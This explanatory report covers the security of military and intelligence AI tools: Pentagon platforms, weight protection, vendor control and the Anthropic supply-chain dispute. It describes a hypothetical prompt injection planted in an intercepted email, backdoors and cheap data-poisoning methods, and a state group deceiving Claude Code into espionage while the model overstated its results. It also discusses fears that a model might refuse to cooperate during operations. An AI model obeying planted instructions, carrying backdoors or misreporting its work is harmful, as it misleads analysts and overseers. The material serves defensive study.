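# Securing the AI tools of defence and intelligence agencies against attack

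## The tools, the networks they run on, and who attacks them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs that range from filling in travel forms to picking out enemy vehicles in satellite pictures. Many of the models come from companies that also sell to the public. The agencies add their own software and connect the models to their own data. Here, an "AI tool" means the model together with the software, data connections and permissions through which staff use it. Securing it means keeping an opponent from corrupting it, misleading it, stealing from it or disabling it. Much of this is ordinary computer security, since an AI tool is software running on servers. The rest is needed because AI models learn their behaviour from examples and can follow text in a document as if it were an instruction.

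The fullest public record comes from the United States, particularly the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025).

### Assistants, platforms and agents

Chat assistants answer typed questions and draft or summarise documents. The Pentagon offers them through GenAI.mil, a web portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude is missing because the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused those terms.

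Officials intend the portal's models for office work, not combat, but an army's office work can still be sensitive. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in Latin America in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. A foreign planner would learn a good deal from reading an exercise order, even though it is not a war plan.

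Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number of AI users at 80,000 in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Department of War's release on Grok gave 1.7 million unique users at the end of August, out of more than 3 million personnel. Graham (2026) then reported more than 2 million GenAI.mil users in a single week in September. Because the August figure is a running total, the higher weekly figure means that either hundreds of thousands of people joined within a month or officials count users in different ways. By any of the recent counts, about half the workforce or more has used the portal.

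Decision-support platforms pull data from many sources onto one screen and suggest what deserves a commander's attention. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme for labelling drone imagery. It now takes in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and marks possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes a March 2026 letter in which the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding.

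*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of Maven users had doubled since January, from about 50,000. It also quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Stanley did not say how many of those targets the software had found first, and Palantir maintains that people select and approve every target. But people who approve targets at that rate rely heavily on what Maven shows them, which makes its underlying data worth attacking. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). One system is easier to guard than ten, but it leaves staff with fewer places to check a result that looks wrong.

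An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software, running code or using accounts. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that an Army team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. The agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

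Staff also build their own agents. In April 2026 a Pentagon official said that they had made 100,000 in about two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). Later figures are inconsistent. In June the Department of War (2026) wrote of "hundreds of thousands", but around the start of July Stanley said "more than 100,000" (quoted in Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). None of these figures gives the number that matters for security, which is how many agents can change something on another system rather than only answer questions from a fixed set of documents.

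### Networks, data grades and the limits of isolation

The Pentagon keeps its computers on separate networks according to the secrecy of what they carry. NIPRNet is for unclassified work, SIPRNet for secret material and JWICS for top-secret intelligence. Only NIPRNet connects to the internet. GenAI.mil serves the unclassified side, although Stanley has said that he wants to take it to higher classification levels. (Edwards also relays a statement that the platform already hosts products from seven companies at secret level and above. This sits badly with Stanley's own words, and with the August announcements of ChatGPT and Grok as new arrivals for unclassified work.)

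Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is not classified but that staff may handle and share only under set rules. It can include technical drawings and maintenance records. The Pentagon grades commercial cloud services by Impact Level, based on the data they may hold. Level 2 is for material cleared for the public, levels 4 and 5 are for CUI, and level 6 is for secret information. All the models on GenAI.mil are accredited at level 5, the highest for unclassified data. Individual military services can set stricter rules. Navy guidance, for example, allows CUI on GenAI.mil but forbids personally identifiable information and health records.

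That accreditation mainly covers the place where the data sit: who can reach the servers, how the provider keeps customers apart, and how it encrypts and logs. In its launch release, the Department of War went further and presented the certificates as "making them secure for operational use". The certificates don't establish that, because a model in a well-guarded data centre can still base its answers on a false document. The same release advertises that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search, which should reduce invented facts but also means that the assistant reads web pages anyone can write. Military Times, citing a former official, reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) help test models before they go onto the portal, so level 5 is not the only check they pass.

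Networks without an internet connection are safer against a casual hacker, but an intelligence network exists to hold material from outside. Analysts need intercepted messages, captured hard drives, foreign news and commercial satellite pictures, so these are brought in every day by controlled transfer, and an opponent wrote or staged some of that material. Model files also come in from outside. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the Pentagon, told Harper's conference audience that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. But the commercial models that such work builds on are made in those same data centres and arrive on the closed network as finished files, followed by software and updates.

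Malicious code has reached closed networks before. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive. Someone plugged the drive into a military laptop in the Middle East in 2008, he wrote, and the code spread on both unclassified and classified systems. Closed networks can also be attacked from inside, by people with valid passwords.

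### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

Computer security traditionally sorts harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means data and programs stay as their owners intended. Availability means the system works when its users need it. A spy who copies Maven's target list violates confidentiality. Adding a hospital to the list violates integrity, and crashing the platform on the first night of a war violates availability.

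The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes AI security more plainly on its *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the old legal definition, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The NSA had announced the centre in September 2023 as an AI security centre within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with industry and foreign partners, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). Stanley's office at the Pentagon has likewise become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO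 Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

The NSA ties its phrase to the three traditional security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the match is close but not exact. Learning the wrong thing is a failure of integrity before anyone uses the tool, doing the wrong thing is a failure of integrity during use, and revealing the wrong thing is a failure of confidentiality. The phrase has no separate verb for a failure of availability, which occurs when a tool does nothing at all because its vendor has withdrawn it or an attacker has flooded it with requests.

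An AI tool can also reveal sensitive information that no single document contains. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example in which a system has authorised access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. If someone asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, its answer is a list of military weak points.

### One imaginary assistant

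A hypothetical assistant helps an analyst on the secret network watch a foreign naval base. A contractor built it from a vendor's language model, an image model that counts ships in satellite pictures, a store of reports, and an account it uses to file a daily summary to other commands. The analyst asks whether anything unusual has happened at the base this week.

Long before that, the vendor trained the language model on text from the open web. An opponent could have planted pages there to corrupt what the model learned, an attack called data poisoning. The aim might be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as the name of one class of submarine. The contractor then fetched the model weights, the file of learned numbers that make up the model, and many free software packages to run it. Any of these could have carried malicious code. The vendor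 remains a risk afterwards, since each update can change how the model answers and a contract dispute can end the supply.

When the question arrives, the assistant looks up related reports in its store and passes them to the model with the question, a step called retrieval. One of the reports is an email that a foreign service wrote expecting it to be intercepted. Among its ordinary sentences, the service has placed text telling any AI that reads it to leave submarines out of the summary. This attack is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model treats the text as an instruction. Meanwhile, the crew at the base has spread painted canvas across a ship's deck, so the image model counts one ship too few.

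The assistant files its summary through its account. If that account can also delete reports or open other collections, anyone who steers the model can do so too. Security staff therefore press for least privilege, which means granting only the access the current task requires. Finally, the system logs the question and the answer. An intruder who read a copy of the log on the contractor's own network would learn what the agency is looking for. Contractors run large parts of these systems. According to Executive Gov, Accenture Federal Services won an $821 million order in July for integration work on the War Data Platform, which supplies data to Pentagon tools.

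The analyst, for her part, sees a fluent paragraph reporting a quiet week.

### Who attacks, and for what

Foreign intelligence services and armed forces have the most to gain from attacking these tools and the most patience. AP's report names China and Russia as the leading adversaries. The NSA's page says adversaries are "using and testing tools" against AI systems for military and economic advantage, but it names no incident, so the public has only the agency's word for this.

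Such a service may want to read what the tool holds, change its answers at a critical moment, or disable it when fighting starts. These aims conflict because using a backdoor to change an answer may expose the backdoor, whereas a service that only reads can go on doing so for years. A competent opponent would probably keep the more damaging options in reserve, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has prepared them.

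Criminals want money, so they steal data to extort its owner, or sell passwords and access to whoever pays, which can include a foreign state. They have little reason to make an AI tool produce subtly wrong intelligence summaries. They also tend to attack weakly defended targets, which are more often suppliers' offices than top-secret networks.

Insiders already have access, and they fall into two groups that need different defences. The first group means harm, or wants money or admiration. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a top-secret clearance, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He had to find the documents himself, but an AI assistant that searches a whole document store and summarises the results would have done that work for him.

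Far more people are just careless or in a hurry. Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent told MeriTalk about a hospitality firm whose human resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app had gained an AI assistant. Some Pentagon staff are rushed too. Jacob Glassman, the official who announced the 100,000 agents, told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil, and that the workforce had lost staff and was under pressure to use the tool.

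### Attacks made with AI

All these attackers can now use AI, which reduces the work their attacks require. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude's output also overstated its results, sometimes listing passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check it. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave them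 little to verify.

Government tests support this. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that examines new models, reported in December 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. Models have improved since then. Test tasks are simpler than attacks on a defended network, so these results are better evidence that the routine part of an attack is getting easier than of what a model could do against SIPRNet.

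GTG-1002 used an AI to attack ordinary computers. An attack on an AI tool instead targets the model, its data or its permissions, and only this kind falls under the NSA's description. One operation can involve both. The group got Claude's help by falsely telling it that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. An opponent who wants a military assistant to accept a false instruction must deceive it in a similar way, and can now use another model to write and test a thousand versions of the message.

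## How a vendor's model is installed, updated and withdrawn

An agency that wants a commercial model can rent it as a service or install a copy of its weights. That choice determines who can read the agency's questions, who can change the model and who can switch it off. Such details rarely become public, but many did through the lawsuit Anthropic brought against the Pentagon in March 2026 over the removal of Claude from military systems. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon received, tested and used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The technical facts come largely from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut.

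### Where the model runs

In the simplest arrangement, the model runs in the vendor's cloud. Agency staff send their questions to the vendor's servers, and the vendor's engineers can replace the model overnight. An intruder on those servers could read the agency's questions and, with deeper access, alter the model for every customer at once. The service also comes with the vendor's commercial restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners corrected this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. However, a refusal during a military operation would do the same damage whether or not it was malicious.

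A government cloud is a separate set of data centres that a company such as Microsoft runs under official accreditation. The vendor gives the cloud company a copy of the model, and the cloud company's administrators then have the most powerful access because they control the machines. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could read the traffic or replace the model without attacking the vendor.

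In an isolated data centre with no internet connection, agency staff and cleared contractors control how the model is installed, updated and withdrawn. To tamper with it, an outsider needs an accomplice or has to corrupt something that the staff will carry in. The agency needs its own hardware and specialists for this arrangement, and it gets new versions later.

Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms. According to the California court, Anthropic supplied the model and then could not "access, alter, or shut down" the installed copy, or read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's lack of access removes one way for the company, or someone who has broken into it, to interfere. But Anthropic's staff, who know best what misuse of Claude looks like,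 would not notice an intruder misusing it, so someone at the Pentagon or its contractor has to read the scores.

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) was the first US guidance written for this situation. The agency issued it with two other US bodies and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for owners of national security systems and defence contractors that install somebody else's model, and it expressly excludes organisations that only use a system others have deployed. An agency that rents a chat service therefore cannot carry out most of the controls below itself, and has to write them into the contract and ask for proof.

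### Moving and guarding the weights

When the file of weights arrives, the NSA advises staff to check its digital signature and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. They should then inspect the model in a separate development zone and scan it for malicious code before it reaches working systems. They should also keep an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof archive and store the keys elsewhere. These checks detect changes made to the file in transit, but not faults that were already present when the vendor signed it.

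A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no logs and no limit on attempts. He can try thousands of misleading messages on his own copy and send the agency only the one that works. If the agency has trained the model further on its own reports, he may also recover some content from those reports. Someone who can also write to the weight store can substitute a different model.

For storage, the NSA recommends encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device) and isolating the store in a highly restricted zone. No administrator should be able to reach the weights alone. The agency also recommends switching off hardware communications that the job does not need, and limiting what the model's interface returns, since detailed outputs can help an attacker reconstruct what the model contains. The weak point is the running model, because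 in most installations the servers must decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever administers those servers may then be able to copy them.

In May 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is defined by the attacker it should withstand, from amateurs at level one to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level five. RAND wrote the scale for AI companies, but it also matters to agencies because an agency's copy of a model is seldom the only one. Protecting that copy at level five does little to keep the model secret if the vendor keeps another at level three. A version made for one government customer is easier to keep secret because fewer people hold it.

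Officials have since addressed risks beyond the model file itself. A later NSA information sheet, summarised in Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, also covers training data, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to help willing companies protect their models, for example by vetting staff and sharing intelligence about threats. It singles out malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. Storing the weights securely does not prevent this, because the rival doesn't need access to them.

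### Permission to run, and connection to data

Before a system runs on a government network, an official must formally accept its remaining risk by granting it an authorization to operate. Vendors tend to advertise other approvals that sound similar. Anthropic had two such approvals, neither of which provides much information about how its model behaves. One was a top-secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, which let the company support classified projects. The other, granted in June 2025, approved Claude for cloud workloads up to Impact Level 5.

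Before each new Claude model was deployed, the cloud providers and the Pentagon ran their own security tests and evaluations, according to the California court. To check the model's behaviour, testers gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its responses with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic answered questions and requests but did not run or supervise the tests.

An official deciding whether to authorize a system can draw on all this evidence, but has to judge the particular combination of model, software and network. The official can approve the system despite known gaps. A later change to the model or its connections makes the approval out of date, because nobody has examined the changed system. If an attacker secretly makes such a change, people will still trust the system because it was approved.

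The model becomes useful, but also more dangerous, once installers connect it to the agency's files. The people who manage those connections now also control access to the files, and someone who compromises their accounts can reach the documents without stealing the model's weights. The NSA recommends separating administrators' accounts from users' and, where possible, basing access on a person's attributes, such as clearance and current assignment. It also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and intermediate states, and having a way to cut all incoming connections in a major incident. The agency therefore needs its own means of shutting off access, and should know who can use it.

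### The vendor's people

Cloud systems need constant repair, and the engineers who know them best work for the vendor. The Pentagon requires people with access to its most sensitive unclassified data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft has a worldwide workforce. ProPublica revealed in 2025 that the company had for nearly a decade used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, as intermediaries between foreign engineers and the Pentagon's cloud.

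An engineer in China would take on a repair request, meet an escort on a video call and send commands for the escort to paste into the government system. Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret clearance, and technical skill was preferred. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the same levels GenAI.mil uses.

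Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, told ProPublica that if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea". He also thought such an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Another designer of the scheme, Pradeep Nair, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica found no proven attack through this route, but acknowledged that one would be hard to detect.

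Microsoft answered that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that a US employee reviewed requests, and that it had described the arrangement to the government. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, likewise said the foreign experts only gave guidance to authorised administrators. That defence is weak, because an escort who pastes in commands without understanding them gives the engineer who wrote them most of what direct access would. Within days of publication, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud support. In August 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an outside audit and a formal letter of concern to the company.

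The escorts supported cloud services in general, and ProPublica did not report that any of them worked on an AI model. But a model in a cloud runs on the same kind of server, and a malicious command there could copy its weights or logs. The scheme failed because it treated a clearance as a substitute for being able to read code. The federal standards for on-site maintenance had required escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared.

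As the court described it, the Claude Gov arrangement kept the vendor's staff further away, but new models can bring them closer again. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. The order cites news reports that the NSA began to deploy it around that time, while the company stayed in frequent contact with several agencies about its use. An agency that seats a vendor's engineers among its own staff gets faster help with such a model, but those engineers become insiders, and their accounts and screens need the same limits as everyone else's.

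### Frozen versions and automatic updates

The programs around a model (the operating system, the database, the code that fetches documents) receive patches like any other software, but the model's weights do not. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model in the conventional way and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

An agency that delays ordinary patches takes a well-understood risk, because attackers study each published fix to find the flaw it corrects, then look for systems that still have it. The risks of freezing a model's weights are less obvious. The model keeps behaving as it did in the tests, as the authorising official wanted, but it doesn't benefit from what the vendor has since learned about resisting hostile instructions, and an opponent has longer to probe the same version. Its answers can also get worse as new equipment,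 place names and code words appear that were not in its training data.

An agency that accepts automatic updates gets improvements immediately but can no longer be sure it is running the model it tested. A new model may be better on average but misread a report format that the old one handled well. The update channel is also a target, because an intruder who controls it can send a corrupted model under the vendor's name to every customer who installs updates without checking them.

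NSA guidance calls for a full evaluation of a changed model's accuracy, performance and security before it is redeployed, and for a ready way to roll back to the last version known to work. This is a reason to patch the surrounding software quickly but leave the model's weights unchanged, and to run a new model alongside the old one on the same questions until the results are good enough to switch. An agency that does this needs spare computing power and people with time to test. If the new model was brought in to close a security gap, rolling back to the old one reopens it.

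### The dispute over Claude

So far the vendor has appeared as somebody an attacker might use. In 2026 the Pentagon came to treat a vendor as the threat.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and in July its digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit and relied entirely on the contract.

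The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave him three days to accept the clause. If he refused, Hegseth would either name the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling firms to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without limits. As Lin later remarked, the second threat implied that the company was essential to national security.

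Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March the Pentagon's Emil Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

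On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September. Other agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An office can drop a chat assistant by blocking a web page, but a contractor who has built a model into a larger product has to find every place where the product calls it, fit another model and test the result. Trade associations told the court that their members faced this kind of re-engineering.

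It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever finished withdrawing Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relying on a CNBC report, states that Claude supported US operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses.

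#### What the government alleged

The government's written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, that the model could contain hidden "biases or backdoors", and that it might "drift" as the company introduced new data. As the court order and lawyers' summaries present them, neither ruling rests on an allegation that Anthropic had tampered with a model, planted a backdoor or stolen data. By August the government had also backed away from the claim that Anthropic retained access to installed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

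The remaining issue was trust. Michael complained that Anthropic had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the record shows no attempt to stop it.

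The government has a case, however, even if no vendor intends sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued, more carefully, that a company may turn down the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Having to phone a supplier in the middle of a battle is plainly a bad procedure. A company that trains a model also shapes its behaviour before the customer receives it. Lin observed that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. That was a fair criticism of the record, but ordinary tests can miss a backdoor if nobody tries the input that triggers it.

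The worry about opacity applies to every vendor. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same could be said of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which the Pentagon kept using, so if opacity is the danger, excluding one company leaves most of that danger in place.

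#### Two courts

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

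On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not claim that Anthropic had bad motives. The majority read this law as not requiring them, and thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law as well.

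The majority also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by a law firm critical of the ruling. On this point the two courts disagree less about the facts than their rulings suggest, because a vendor may be unable to change the running copy and still decide what goes into the next one. That influence is limited if the customer tests each new model and can decline it, but it is close to control if updates install automatically.

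On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former senior officials supported the request in a filing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their argument that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before assembling its reasons, and that companies would now hesitate to build in safeguards. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

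The September ruling stands unless the full court steps in. Pentagon contractors may have to report where they use Claude on government work, and stop if told to. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department gave an assurance in the California case that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. That scope is odd from a security point of view, because someone who truly feared sabotage would worry about that code at least as much as about a chat assistant's answers.

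### The rule against vendor control

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's complaint into policy for all suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that neither a company nor an adversary has the "capability" to block the use of an AI system on which missions depend, to switch it off or degrade it, or to make material changes to it. The memorandum's punctuation leaves unclear whether the qualification that follows, about the government's "knowledge and approval", applies only to modification or to the whole list. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies it to the whole list, which would let a vendor keep the power to disable a system as long as it cannot use that power without prior approval.

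The word "capability" matters because a contract can forbid a vendor to switch off a service, and make it pay damages if it does, but the vendor would still be able to do so, as would anyone who broke into its systems. Only the way the system is built can remove that ability. Taken literally, the clause is hard to reconcile with any mission tool that runs in a vendor's own cloud, because the vendor can always stop the service. A static copy on servers that the agency controls comes much closer to meeting the clause, and Claude Gov, as Lin described it, was such a copy as far as Anthropic's own control was concerned. Even then, the cloud company that owns the servers is also a "commercial entity" and could shut them down.

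The memorandum leaves other cases unclear. It does not define a material modification, so an agency must decide whether a changed safety filter counts. It also does not specify whether a vendor "degrades" a system by refusing to supply the next version, which leaves the tool running but increasingly out of date. A limit on use that exists only in writing, like Anthropic's, gives the company no technical means of preventing that use, but the dispute suggests that officials would treat the limit as a breach of the spirit of the rule.

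As a penalty, agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant written exceptions of up to a year. Ending a contract removes the tool, which is the loss that the clause is meant to prevent. An exception can cover the changeover only if the agency has a replacement ready. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the policy will become contract requirements. The wording of those requirements will matter more than the memorandum. A useful clause would require the vendor to deliver the weights for storage on government premises and to supply signed updates that install only when an official accepts them. It would also require a test in which the agency disconnects the vendor and checks whether the tool still works.

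### Whether several vendors are safer than one

The White House blames earlier policy for leaving the armed forces dependent on single vendors, and NSPM-11 calls for models from several. Whether using several vendors makes a tool safer depends on the kind of harm.

Each extra interchangeable vendor makes a loss of service less likely but a breach more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year and a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach, independently of the others. With three vendors instead of one, the chance of losing all service falls from one in 20 to 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, while the chance that at least one vendor suffers a serious breach rises from 5 per cent to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

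In practice, shared hosting and the work of switching reduce the benefit of having several vendors. Three models in one company's cloud share its administrators and its faults, so they can fail together. Vendors are interchangeable only where someone has already done the work of switching. A model that takes over a targeting or intelligence task needs its own tests and approval, and the instructions staff wrote for the old model may not work on the new one. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, but his order allowed six months for the change.

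The risk of leaks is easier to manage. If an agency keeps a second vendor's model on its own servers and sends that vendor no data, a breach at the vendor exposes the model's weights but none of the agency's questions. The agency can also divide its work among vendors so that a breach at one doesn't reveal everything. It can compare two models' answers to check for errors, although models trained on the same public text may repeat the same falsehood.

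For a tool that commanders rely on in war, it is better to buy one well-guarded main model and one tested substitute that is already in place than many assistants. Each assistant has its own connection to the agency's data, so adding more of them gives attackers more entry points without a matching gain in safety. A substitute would also have helped in the one large interruption on record, in February 2026, when federal offices lost Claude because their own government ordered them to stop using it, not because the vendor switched it off or a foreign service attacked it.

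## Corrupted training data, models and software components

An agency that keeps its own copy of a model still depends on the people who collected its training text, trained it, and wrote the free software that loads and runs it. An opponent who compromises any of these people or their machines can corrupt the tool before the agency switches it on. They can plant false examples in the training data, change the finished weights, or hide malicious code in a software package or the model file.

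Security staff know malicious code well and have scanners for it. Corrupted training data and corrupted models are harder to find because they change what the model has learned. Every program on the server still runs as it should, and the fault lies somewhere among the model's billions of parameters.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a vendor's training data by controlling some of the web pages the vendor collects, without breaking into its systems. *AI Data Security*, published by the NSA and its US and allied partners in May 2025, describes two cheap ways of doing this.

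Some large picture datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a site's owner has let its domain name lapse, an attacker can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses, so developers download pictures that the list's curator never saw. The NSA calls this split-view poisoning. It estimates that buying enough domain names for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in one case only $60. A second method, frontrunning, works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its contents twice a month at known times, and an attacker can change pages just before the copy is made, too late for volunteers to correct them. The NSA cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way.

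Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

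The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

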